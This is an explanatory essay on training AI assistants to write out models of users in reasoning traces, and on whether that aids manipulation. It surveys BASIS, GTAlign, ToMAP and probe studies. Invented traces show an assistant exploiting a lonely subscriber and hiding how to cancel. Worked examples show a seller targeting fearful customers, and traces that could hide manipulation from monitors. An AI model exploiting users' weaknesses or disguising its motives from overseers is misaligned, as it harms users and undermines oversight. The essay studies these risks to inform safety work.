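# Explicit user modeling in reasoning traces and the risk of manipulation

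## User models, reasoning traces and manipulation: what is being asked

Explicit user modeling is the practice of having an AI assistant write down, before it answers, what the user wants, believes and feels, and what they stand to gain or lose from each outcome. Some developers train assistants to do this because an assistant that understands the user better should be more helpful. The same understanding could also help a system persuade or manipulate the user. It remains unsettled whether such training makes a system better at influencing people, what would lead a system to use its description of the user against them, and whether someone reading the description could detect this.

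Suppose a woman pays $15 a month for an online book club that meets on video calls. She tells the club's AI assistant that she moved to the city in March, still knows nobody and has joined only two calls, and asks whether to cancel. Before replying, the assistant works through her message in text she does not see. Here are two invented versions of that text.

> She's new in town, lonely, and a bit embarrassed about not using the club. Money seems tight. She thinks everyone on the calls already knows each other. The Thursday group is mostly newcomers, and she may not know that. I'll tell her, explain how to cancel, and let her choose.

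> She's new in town, lonely, and a bit embarrassed about not using the club. Money seems tight. She thinks everyone on the calls already knows each other. Loneliness will keep her paying, so I'll dwell on how quiet her evenings will be without the club and leave out how to cancel.

The description of the woman is the same, word for word. Only the last lines separate the helping trace from the retention trace.

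### Written and unwritten user models

Assistants of this kind run on large language models, which produce text a fragment at a time, with everything written so far affecting what comes next. Models tend to answer hard questions better if they first write out some working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A sentence about the user in the trace can therefore change the answer. But it may also have no effect, and the trace may leave out something that did affect the answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well a trace reflects what produced the answer.

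Reinforcement learning shapes the trace as well as the answer. The training software has the model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a number (the reward) and adjusts the network so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Even if the reward depends only on the final answer, the kinds of working that tend to come before good answers become more common. Developers can also score the trace directly. In *BASIS* (2026), a test and training set-up for assistants that have to reckon with what a user believes, the model fills in marked fields for the user's belief and profile before it proposes a solution. The reward for an attempt is

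$$r = 0.1\,r_{format} + 0.25\,r_b + 0.25\,r_p + 0.4\,r_{sol}$$

where the terms score the layout, the inferred belief, the inferred profile and the solution. Half the reward comes from getting the person right. The solution term determines what that knowledge is for, and in *BASIS* it rewards solving the user's problem. A company could, hypothetically, put months of continued subscription in its place. The belief and profile terms would go on training the same skill, and the retention trace is roughly what one would expect to come out.

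A user model is what the system represents about the person using it. It can include payoffs, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for one party, such as the $15 a member saves by leaving a club or the $15 the club loses. In explicit user modeling, the system writes the user model in its reasoning trace. But a network may also have a user model in its internal activity that it never writes down.

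In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a user model that LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, held internally but did not write out. They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the network's activity, and the best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. They then shifted that activity toward the pattern for a poorer user. The chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii, but after the shift it said that no direct flights existed.

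Those accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. Language models played the users in the conversations, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) showed that word and letter patterns alone, without a language model, predict the same four attributes with 92 to 98 percent accuracy. High probe accuracy therefore can't establish that the network has a user model, though it doesn't rule one out. The flight result is stronger evidence, but it shows what happens when researchers intervene on the network, which doesn't establish what the network had inferred about any user.

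In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models real conversations and adversarial prompts, and asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user. They learned a compact internal vector from which the model could reproduce its own answers, then edited that vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the user's inferred intent from adversarial to benign cut refusals of the same harmful requests from 98 to 62 percent. Changing the inferred gender had no more effect than a random edit of equal size. The edits were imprecise, and in that model an edit aimed at one attribute also flipped answers about the others 37 percent of the time on average. Still, something in the model behaves like a judgment of the user and affects what the model does.

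Much larger systems also respond to who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognize the user as a particular AI researcher. Holmov and colleagues, who cite that work, write that the models rarely say so. They add that suppressing explicit statements about the user may not stop a model from acting on its user model, and may only make that user model harder to inspect.

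### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

The most useful definitions come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restated them for a set of experiments with 10,101 people. In these definitions, persuasion is an umbrella term for any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behavior. Some writers use it more narrowly. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which El-Sayed and colleagues call rational persuasion.

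| Form of influence | How it works | In the book-club case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence, and leaves room to weigh them | The assistant mentions that the Thursday group is mostly newcomers |
| Manipulation | Gets around or weakens the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information | The assistant dwells on her quiet evenings so that she stops weighing the cost |
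| Deception | A special case of manipulation: deliberately causes a false belief | The assistant says the group has been asking after her, when nobody has |
| Nudging | Changes how the options are laid out | The assistant lists "pause for a month" above "cancel" |
| Coercion | Forcibly restricts the person's options | The assistant threatens to publish her private messages if she leaves |

Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body.

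On these definitions, the concern is exploitative user modeling rather than the description of the woman itself. Exploitative user modeling means using a user model to choose an influence that works because of the person's weakness or ignorance and that serves an aim other than their own. The retention trace uses her loneliness this way, and also her ignorance, by leaving out how to cancel. Personalization, fitting an answer to what one knows about the individual, carries little inherent harm according to El-Sayed and colleagues, and can even be a responsibility: a person with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to them. But personalization also makes manipulation more effective, since someone prone to anxiety is an easier target for fearmongering.

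Google DeepMind's researchers also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm depends on what happens afterwards, and rational persuasion can cause it too. If the retention message works and the woman stays, joins the Thursday calls and makes two friends, the assistant has wronged her even though she is better off. But if she cancels after the assistant gives her honest facts, and loses her only regular conversation of the week, she suffers outcome harm without process harm. The distinction matters in practice because a monitor can look for a bad process in a trace before anyone knows the outcome, whereas the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

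Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be entirely open. He is replying to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), in which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that online manipulation is covert influence that exploits weak points in a person's decision-making. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father openly and repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she feels guilty and cancels the trip. On Klenk's account, a manipulator M (a) aims for a person S to do, think or feel something through some method, and (b) disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons S has for doing, thinking or feeling it. In later versions, this is called the indifference view, and applying it to an influence means asking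 why the influencer chose that method over another.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, contrasts the view with accounts close to Google DeepMind's. Klenk argues that defining manipulation as bypassing rational deliberation covers too much, since people accept testimony and rely on sensible rules of thumb without deliberating. The definition also leaves out charm and peer pressure, which need not bypass reason. Accounts that require an intention to trick are poorly suited to software, because a program that tests several page designs and automatically keeps the one that sells best can arrive at a manipulative design that nobody intended. Reinforcement learning on a retention reward would work in much the same way.

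The retention trace as written is manipulation on either account, but the two accounts would classify it differently if it ended, "The Thursday group is mostly newcomers. That fact will keep her paying, so use it." The woman would then receive the same true and relevant fact that the helping trace would have given her. By the 2024 definition, which is based on what the user receives, this is rational persuasion. For Klenk it is manipulation, provided the assistant chose the fact only for its effect and would have played on her loneliness had that worked better. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, discusses a parallel case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician offers voters good arguments only because that looks like the way to win. The 2026 restatement complicates the comparison, because Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals,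 and the assistant's goal here is hidden. If the assistant told her openly that the club wanted to keep her as a customer, the message would meet their standard for rational persuasion but would still be manipulation for Klenk.

This matters for anyone trying to detect manipulation by reading. Klenk points out that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to a harmless conversation, so it is hard to classify from the words alone. A trace may record why the assistant chose those words. Klenk also suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The account still needs a fuller explanation of what it means to reveal reasons, and Klenk concedes that it may end up counting all generative AI as manipulative. Klenk also doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents manipulate small children. Google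 DeepMind's definition is easier to use for scoring messages, but Klenk's question is better suited to a trace.

### The worry in four premises, and the opposing hope

The case for alarm about explicit user modeling needs four claims to hold together.

1. Training on written user models improves a system's modeling of minds, beyond what it could do already.
2. Better modeling of minds makes a system more persuasive.
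3. Some incentive, in training or in the business around the system, turns that persuasive power against users.
4. Someone monitoring the reasoning traces would not reliably catch it.

The first two claims concern theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and predict behavior from them. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, warns that stronger theory of mind could let a system or its developers build unwarranted trust and exploit psychological vulnerabilities. This is more a plausible inference than a finding. Guessing that a woman is lonely is a different skill from working out which sentence would keep her subscribed. The second skill is called planning theory of mind, which means using a causal understanding of someone's mental states to plan how to change them. A model could get better at guessing mental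 states without getting much better at planning how to change them, and it could also persuade people well by other means.

Street's *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) lists three routes to misuse: a tendency that emerges by accident, developers with commercial incentives, and outsiders with malicious goals. It also describes a milder failure, in which a system that predicts how an answer will make someone feel learns to please them now in ways that work against what they want in the long run. Training on users' approval may reinforce this behavior.

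The fourth claim concerns the trace monitor, a person or a second model that reads traces and flags bad conduct. Monitorability is how reliably such a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behavior from the trace. Some traces would be easy to flag. In examples from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted in the trace a decision to leave a famous man off a list. One model went on to plan an "honorable mention" to soften the omission, and another noted that the user would not see its thoughts about it. These are real counterparts to the retention trace, although the researchers supplied the bad idea. A harder trace to flag might read: "She is isolated and the calls would do her good, so it would be unkind to bring up cancelling." If training on retention had already inclined the model to keep her, that sentence would be motivated reasoning,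 a justification for what the model was going to do anyway, but a monitor could mistake it for concern.

If the first claim is false, companies may still misuse user models, but training assistants to write them down would not add to the danger. The other claims would be much less worrying if the fourth were false, at least where someone reads the traces and has the power to act on them.

The same text can also be a reason for hope. An assistant needs some model of a person to help them well. In Street's example, someone who asks for help filing a tax return might want an adviser, a walk through the form or an explanation of how filing works, and an assistant that can't tell which will often give the wrong help. If the assistant has to have a user model, there is a case for writing it down. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes systems that keep explicit, revisable hypotheses about a user's beliefs,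 goals and emotions, hold several competing explanations of the same behavior, and justify their actions by citing the hypothesis behind them and how uncertain it was.

Chen and colleagues tried a modest version of this, using their probes to display the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, as inferred by the chatbot, on a dashboard beside the chat. They let 19 people, mostly students and researchers, see and change these inferences. Participants valued the display, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. A written user model could give users far more to correct than four demographic labels. The woman in the book club could tell the assistant that money isn't tight, or ask why it thought her loneliness was relevant. This can protect her only if she, or someone acting for her, sees the description and it is the one the assistant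 used to produce its answer.

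## Methods that train assistants to write out what the user wants, believes and gains

Several research groups have trained language models to write down a user model before answering, and others have got models to do this with instructions alone. The methods differ in what the model has to write about the user and in whose benefit the training reward measures. The second difference matters more for manipulation.

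### A goal the assistant cannot observe

The older theory of such assistants is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs, but only the human knows what the payoffs depend on. Both players try to maximize

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the two players' actions, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\theta$ is the goal that the robot can't see. Since both receive the same $R$, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, contrast this with training on human ratings, where an assistant can score well by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, fooling the user gains the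 assistant nothing, because its score depends on the user's real goal. They trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans. With a simulated builder, it cut the builder's actions from about 200 to 158, and the pair finished more of the house.

The catch is that someone has to know the real goal in order to compute the score. In Minecraft the training software holds the finished house. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, found a way to do something similar with a language model. They took complete descriptions of images, removed some of the details, and had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ask a simulated user about what was missing. The reward was

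$$u_{rec} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i \chi_i}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

where $H$ is the set of removed details, $w_i$ is the importance of detail $i$, and $\chi_i$ is 1 if the assistant's final description includes it and 0 otherwise. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match a reference image more closely while asking fewer questions.

No dataset records what the woman in the book club would choose if she knew everything relevant. A developer training an assistant for her would have to rely instead on a judge's opinion, her ratings or the club's revenue, and would lose the assistance game's protection against deception.

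An assistant can also infer a user's goal without writing anything about it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a flight-booking assistant that sees which flight a user prefers in each round and infers how much that user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. The researchers had to read the assistant's beliefs from the network's activity with linear probes, the kind of classifier Chen and colleagues used for their dashboard.

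### Writing down payoffs for both sides

In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model write down the user's gains and the assistant's before it replies. The method treats a conversation as a game in which the user can ask a vague or detailed question, and the assistant can answer directly, ask a clarifying question, or answer and add a question of its own. Each of the six combinations has one payoff for the user and one for the assistant.

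In their illustration, the user and the assistant each get 1 when the user asks a vague question and the assistant answers directly. Each would get 3 if the user asked a detailed question and the assistant gave an answer with a follow-up, but neither gains by changing alone. The assistant gets 0 from either of its other replies to a vague question, and the user gets 0 for asking a detailed question if the assistant answers directly. The way out is for the assistant to accept 0 for one turn and ask a clarifying question. Being specific then raises the user's payoff from 1 to 2, and on the next turn both get 3.

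The situation that Zhu and colleagues call a prisoner's dilemma is closer to a coordination problem, which the assistant can solve by asking first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but here the user does better by being specific once the assistant has asked.

The trained model works through four steps:

1. It compares the three possible replies in two to five sentences, considering things like the risk of error, the user's time and the cost of computing.
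2. It fills in a table of all six combinations, with a number for the user and a number for the assistant in each cell, roughly between −5 and 5.
3. It discards any combination that another one beats for both sides, and picks the best of the rest.
4. It writes the reply.

The main text defines "best" as the highest geometric mean of the two payoffs, while the training prompt defines it as the highest sum, with ties broken in the user's favor. The prompt also instructs the model, when writing the reply, "Do not mention payoffs or the analysis tags", so a user who sees only the reply never learns what payoff the assistant assigned to her.

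This user model is limited. It estimates how much the user would gain from a clarifying question, but it doesn't include her beliefs, fears or recent friendships.

The training reward is a separate calculation, made after the model has finished. It combines a score for the user, $U$, with a score for the assistant, $L$:

$$U = 0.5\,Q + 0.2\,\ell_U + 0.3\,c \qquad L = 0.4\,Q + 0.2\,\ell_L + 0.2\,f + 0.2\,g \qquad W = \sqrt{UL}$$

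$Q$ is the quality of the answer. The terms $\ell_U$ and $\ell_L$ reward a suitable length for each side, $c$ falls when a long reasoning trace keeps the user waiting, $f$ checks that the trace follows the four-step format, and $g$ scores the payoff table. The geometric mean $W$ penalizes lopsided results. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5; a plain average would give 0.5 for both. Zhu and colleagues call $L$ the "LLM welfare", but it mostly measures answer quality and tidiness and includes no revenue or company interest.

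The table score $g$ checks that the model solves its own table correctly and that the two payoffs within a cell differ, but not whether the numbers are true of the user. Zhu and colleagues added the second check because some models in training gave both sides equal payoffs in every cell, which left no trade-off to reason about. The fix is sensible, but it reverses the assistance game, in which both sides have the same payoffs by design. A model trained this way loses reward for writing that its interests and the user's coincide, even when they do.

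Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions drawn from a pool of 9,000 that covered competition mathematics, writing, ambiguous factual questions and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. They first trained it to imitate worked examples from two larger models, then used reinforcement learning. Its $W$ averaged 7.2 percent above that of the best comparison model on held-out questions of the same kinds, and 10.5 percent above on three datasets it hadn't trained on. Three annotators rated its replies 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.73 for the model that had only imitated examples and 3.46 for the original. Zhu and colleagues' introduction reports the gain over the imitation-only model as an "11.3% improvement in user satisfaction", but the annotators were rating replies to test questions, not to their own questions.

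The largest change was on ambiguous questions. The original model handled 4 percent of them properly, by asking what the user meant or covering several readings, and the GTAlign model handled 94 percent properly. But versions trained with the user's score alone, the assistant's score alone or a plain average of the two reached 91 to 93 percent, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on these questions and little came from the geometric mean.

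It is also unclear how much the payoff table contributes. The version trained on the user's score alone had no incentive to write the table, and it mostly stopped doing so. Here is how it compares with GTAlign, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Test | User's score, trained for the user alone | User's score, GTAlign | Answer quality, trained for the user alone | Answer quality, GTAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
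| Mathematics | 0.378 | 0.417 | 0.455 | 0.498 |
| Writing | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.662 | 0.762 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.735 | 0.656 | 0.900 | 0.923 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 0.751 | 0.622 | 0.725 | 0.980 |

On three of the four tests, the user's score was higher without the table, partly because the score penalizes long traces and a table makes the trace longer. GTAlign's answers were better on all four tests. A version trained on the same reward for answers, but with ordinary reasoning in place of the table, would settle whether the table itself improves the answers, but Zhu and colleagues didn't train one.

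### Editing the payoffs halfway through an answer

GTAlign lets a provider's interests affect the answer through a feature designed for changes in pricing. Under a flat subscription, the provider saves money when replies are short, and the user doesn't care either way. When the user pays by the token (a word or piece of a word), short replies save the user money and long ones earn the provider more. To adapt a model trained for one arrangement to the other, Zhu and colleagues stop it just after it has written the payoff table, subtract a token cost from one side's payoffs, and let it continue from the edited table. In their example, they switch from a subscription to paying by the token and subtract the cost from the user's payoffs. The model then answers directly instead of asking a clarifying question.

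Subtracting a token cost from the payoffs in the table serves the user, who is now paying for every word. The result is also some evidence that the table affects the reply, though Zhu and colleagues give only an example and no success rate. Anyone who can make this edit can make others, and they acknowledge in their ethics statement that a provider could redefine the payoffs to steer users toward interactions that are more profitable for the provider and less helpful for users.

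They offer two reassurances. The first is that the table is explicit, so people can audit it. But the provider edits the table, so this helps only if someone else can see it. The second is the geometric mean, which falls to zero if the user gets nothing. However, the geometric mean is part of the training reward, and any editing happens after training. When the model reads the table, it follows the rule in the prompt, which is to use the sum.

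The feature couldn't currently do the book-club member much harm. The assistant chooses between three styles of reply, and an edit can make it ask more or fewer questions. It could exploit her loneliness only if the table included that option.

### Writing down what the user believes

*BASIS* has the model write more about the person, because people often ask for the wrong thing. In its opening example, a developer gets an error message about a missing software package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment where it isn't available. Reinstalling it does nothing, so the assistant can only help by working out what the developer believes and noticing that it is false. To find out how common this is, the researchers had software engineers read 100 long coding sessions between real users and AI agents. In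 47 of them, the user's instruction was incomplete, wrong or both. The agent recognized the problem and acted on it in 9 of those sessions.

The benchmark has 390 invented scenarios about software, personal preferences, culture and education. Each has a true state of affairs, a user with a false belief about it, a profile that explains the belief, and a record of up to ten things the user has tried. A judge model grades the inferred belief, the inferred profile and the proposed solution against checklists. It agreed with human graders 83 to 87 percent of the time.

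For the training experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 6,522 further examples, with dedicated tokens for the belief and profile fields and the weighted reward described earlier. These are its scores out of 100 before and after training, with all ten turns of history available:

| Domain | Belief | Profile | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 31.9 → 41.9 | 18.0 → 23.8 | 47.5 → 58.3 |
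| Culture | 40.9 → 52.4 | 19.4 → 21.1 | 24.8 → 33.8 |
| Software | 41.3 → 49.4 | 22.1 → 28.8 | 25.7 → 33.7 |
| Education | 23.8 → 37.8 | 15.1 → 19.2 | 28.5 → 38.7 |

This is direct evidence for the first premise of the case for alarm, that training on written user models improves a system's modeling of minds. The culture scores are the most convincing, because the training examples included no culture scenarios. Without a user history, the solution scores rose by only 3 to 6 points, so the model seems to have learned mainly to draw on what the user has already done. It is still poor at describing people, and all its profile scores are below 30. The only comparison is with the untrained model, so the reward for solutions may have improved the solutions more than the belief and profile rewards did.

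Larger models benefited from modeling the user without being trained to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions averaged 26.0 when the researchers told it to reason step by step, and 37.5 when they told it to infer the user's belief and profile and use them. The model already had much of the skill and used it when told to write down a user model. If that holds generally, this kind of training adds less to the danger from a frontier model than to the danger from a small one.

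*BASIS* reports two further experiments that bear on misuse. In one, models were given the belief and profile of a different user, and their solutions were worse on average than with no description, so the models were evidently relying on the description. In the other, Qwen3-8B was given descriptions written by various models, and its solutions mostly improved, by as much as 12.6 points. That figure overstates the benefit, because a judge with access to the answer checklists had first picked the best descriptions. Still, one system can evidently use a user model written by another. A company could have a helpful assistant write one and give it to a sales system that had inferred nothing about the user on its own.

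Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, reconstruct a person's mind at answer time, with no training. Their software goes through a story step by step, recording what a character could have observed, what the character would then believe, and what action would follow from that belief and the character's goal. Its main rule is that beliefs change only through what the character could see or hear:

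$$B_t = \Gamma(B_{t-1}, O_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the belief at step $t$, $O_t$ is the observation and $\Gamma$ is the set of updating rules. Averaged over five theory-of-mind tests, this raised the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 51 to 92 percent, and Claude Opus reached 96 percent with it. But the "users" are characters in short stories, and a version that ran on hand-written rules, with no language model at all, scored 76 percent. Qian and colleagues take that as a warning that some of these tests overestimate how well models understand minds.

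### When the same user model serves the seller

Neither GTAlign's reward nor the one in *BASIS* contains a seller's profit. An invented example shows what would change if a reward did.

An insurance company's assistant is talking to a customer who is afraid of a ruinous hospital bill. It can recommend the cheap plan, which covers everything she needs, or it can sell her the premium plan by playing on that fear. The cheap plan is worth 8 to her and 3 to the company. The premium plan is worth 3 to her and 7 to the company. Suppose the assistant gives the company's payoff a weight of $w$ and hers a weight of $1-w$. The two options then score

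$$\text{cheap: } 8(1-w) + 3w = 8 - 5w \qquad \text{premium: } 3(1-w) + 7w = 3 + 4w$$

and they are equal when $5 = 9w$, so the choice flips at $w = 5/9$, or about 0.56. With equal weights the cheap plan wins by 5.5 to 5. At $w = 0.6$ the premium plan wins by 5.4 to 5.

The user model is the same whether $w$ is above or below 5/9. It accurately records that she is afraid of hospital bills and would be much better off with the cheap plan. Once $w$ is above 5/9, making the model more accurate would not help her, because how the assistant uses its knowledge of her depends on $w$, which is not part of the user model.

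A geometric mean like GTAlign's wouldn't reliably protect her either. With the current payoffs, it favors the cheap plan, at $\sqrt{8 \times 3} \approx 4.9$ against $\sqrt{3 \times 7} \approx 4.6$ for the premium plan. If the company raises its own payoff for the premium plan from 7 to 9, that plan's score rises to about 5.2 and the assistant sells it to her. The geometric mean and the sum of the payoffs both switch to the premium plan once the company's payoff for it passes 8.

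It might seem to follow that knowledge of the user is harmless in itself and only the weights matter. But that knowledge also affects what is profitable. Suppose that 20 percent of customers are fearful, and that the appeal to fear earns the company only 1 with everyone else, because most of them find it off-putting and leave. Take a seller that cares about nothing but the company's payoff ($w = 1$):

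| What the seller does | Earns from a fearful customer | Earns from anyone else | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the cheap plan to everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses the appeal on everyone | 7 | 1 | 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.2 |
| Uses the appeal only on the fearful | 7 | 3 | 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.8 |

A seller that doesn't care about its customers still recommends the cheap plan to all of them if it can't tell which ones are fearful. Once it can, it earns an extra 0.8 per customer by singling out the fearful ones, and each fearful customer ends up with 3 instead of 8.

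The seller must recognize fearful customers fairly well, though not perfectly, for the appeal to be worth using. It gains 4 when it uses the appeal on a fearful customer and loses 2 when it uses it on anyone else, so the appeal is worth using if the chance that a customer is fearful is above one in three. If the seller correctly flags 60 percent of fearful customers and wrongly flags 30 percent of the others, it averages exactly 3, the same as recommending the cheap plan to everyone. At 90 and 10 percent, it averages 3.56. Training that rewards accurate profiles could move a system from the first level of accuracy to the second, which would make exploitation worthwhile for a seller with a high enough $w$. For an assistant with $w$ below 5/9, the appeal isn't worth using on a fearful customer even with that improvement.

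The example assumes that the customer's benefit and the company's can be measured on one scale, which is hard to do with real people. It also ignores what happens after the sale. If a fearful customer who later felt cheated would cost the company more than 4 in refunds, complaints or lost business, targeting her wouldn't pay. If more than a third of customers are fearful, using the appeal on everyone earns the seller more than recommending the cheap plan to everyone, so a seller could profit from a common weakness without any model of the individual.

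In a real system, the weight $w$ would be implicit in whatever the training rewarded. Reinforcement learning on user feedback can produce this kind of targeting without anyone designing it.

The example also gives the seller an appeal that works. GTAlign and BASIS train models to describe a person and choose a reply or solution that suits them, but neither tests whether a model can find words that would change that person's mind. ToMA and ToMAP come closer to testing this. Researchers trained both systems to influence another party using a model of that party's mind.

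## Models trained to persuade with a model of the other party's mind

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a language model is more persuasive when it has a model of its listener's mind. They trained small models to persuade a listener to accept a claim, with and without an estimate of what the listener believed. The listener was another language model, prompted to oppose the claim at the start. The claims were controversial, for example that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment.

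### A persuader that predicts objections

Before each turn, ToMAP gives the persuader a short list of objections the listener may have, with an estimate of how strongly the listener holds each one. The "counterclaim predictor" that produces the objections is the persuader model itself, prompted to list reasons for the opposite view. The "attitude predictor", a small separate classifier, makes the estimates from the conversation so far. It picks the correct level of agreement out of five 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a prompted GPT-4o and 20 percent for random guessing.

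In a debate about the US vice presidency, for instance, the persuader reads that the listener's agreement is 7 out of 8 for the point that the vice president is next in line, but only 4 out of 8 for the point about breaking ties in the Senate. It then analyzes the listener's attitudes and plans a strategy in a private "thought" before writing the argument that the listener sees. So the persuader works from a written user model, part of which other software fills in. If the persuader were arguing that the book-club member should stay, the list might include "I never use it" and "everyone on the calls already knows each other". A low number beside the remark about the calls would show the persuader where she was easiest to move.

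Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so Han and colleagues ask the listener about both. The agreement score is

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}$$

where $s(Q)$ is the listener's rating of the claim, from 0 for "disagree" to 4 for "agree", and $s(\neg Q)$ is its rating of the opposite claim. A listener that partly disagrees with the claim (1) and partly agrees with its opposite (3) has a score of 0.25. The reward for a turn depends on the scores before and after it:

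$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S_{after} - S_{before}}{1 - S_{before}} & \text{if } S_{after} \ge S_{before} \\[2ex] \dfrac{S_{after} - S_{before}}{S_{before}} & \text{if } S_{after} < S_{before} \end{cases}$$

When a turn raises the listener's agreement, the persuader earns a reward equal to the gain divided by the distance that remained to full agreement. Moving a listener from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.33, while moving one from 0.75 to 1 earns 1. Smaller terms enforce the format and penalize repetition and long arguments. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid unverified information, but no part of the reward depends on whether the claim is true or whether the listener is better off believing it.

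### What the persuasion training added and what the predictors added

The comparison has three versions of each persuader: the original model, one trained by reinforcement learning with no information about the listener, and one trained with both predictors. The measure is the agreement shift, the rise in $S$, in percentage points, over a conversation in which each side speaks three times. Both persuaders were trained against Qwen2.5-7B, then tested on it and on two listeners not used in training. Each single-listener figure below is an average over three collections of topics.

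| Persuader | Listener | Original model | Reinforcement learning alone | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.44 | 14.70 | 19.19 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 5.38 | 12.88 | 11.25 |
| | Phi-4 | 21.47 | 16.21 | 21.99 |
| | **All three** | **11.76** | **14.60** | **17.48** |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.07 | 19.03 | 23.83 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 7.85 | 17.66 | 18.86 |
| | Phi-4 | 19.19 | 28.61 | 30.35 |
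| | **All three** | **12.37** | **21.76** | **24.35** |

GPT-4o, a far larger model, averaged 12.54 with no persuasion training. Both ToMAP persuaders scored well above it, but the predictors account for only part of their lead. Persuasion training added 2.8 points for the Qwen persuader and 9.4 for the Llama persuader, and the predictors then added 2.9 and 2.6 points, respectively. *ToMAP* reports a 26 percent relative gain from the predictors, but the averages in its main results work out to 20 percent for Qwen and 12 percent for Llama.

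Some of the results behind the Qwen average are also odd. Against Llama 3.1, the predictors made the persuader worse on all three collections of topics. Against Phi-4, reinforcement learning alone had made it less persuasive than the original model, and adding the predictors did little more than restore the original level. Taken together, the two persuaders gained most against Qwen2.5-7B, whose attitudes the attitude predictor had learned from. The predictor may misjudge Llama 3.1, but that wouldn't explain why the other persuader did slightly better against Llama 3.1 when it used the predictor.

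Listing the listener's objections didn't help without the attitude scores. A Qwen persuader trained with the objections but no attitude scores averaged 11.86 against Qwen2.5-7B, below the 14.70 it reached with neither. But the attitude scores didn't have to be very accurate. The predictor is wrong about 40 percent of the time, yet when Han and colleagues replaced its predictions with the listener's actual attitudes, the average rose only from 19.19 to 19.42.

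Knowing the other party's objections and attitudes also did little for models without persuasion training. With this information, GPT-4o's score against Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.17 to 11.69, less than the 12.10 it reached when the prompt only encouraged longer thought. The original Qwen persuader got slightly worse. After ToMAP training, the same Qwen model scored 14.47 without the information and 19.19 with it. For the case for alarm, the paper's most important result is probably that better modeling of minds made these systems much more persuasive only after training had rewarded them for persuading.

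ToMAP's persuader didn't use especially underhand tactics. GPT-4o labeled them and found that the persuader conceded points, sought common ground and answered objections in advance more often than the original model, and used rhetoric and appeals to what other people do less often. Much of that could be rational persuasion. However, the experiment could hardly have uncovered exploitative user modeling, because a language model told to doubt a claim about the minimum wage has no loneliness or fear of hospital bills to exploit.

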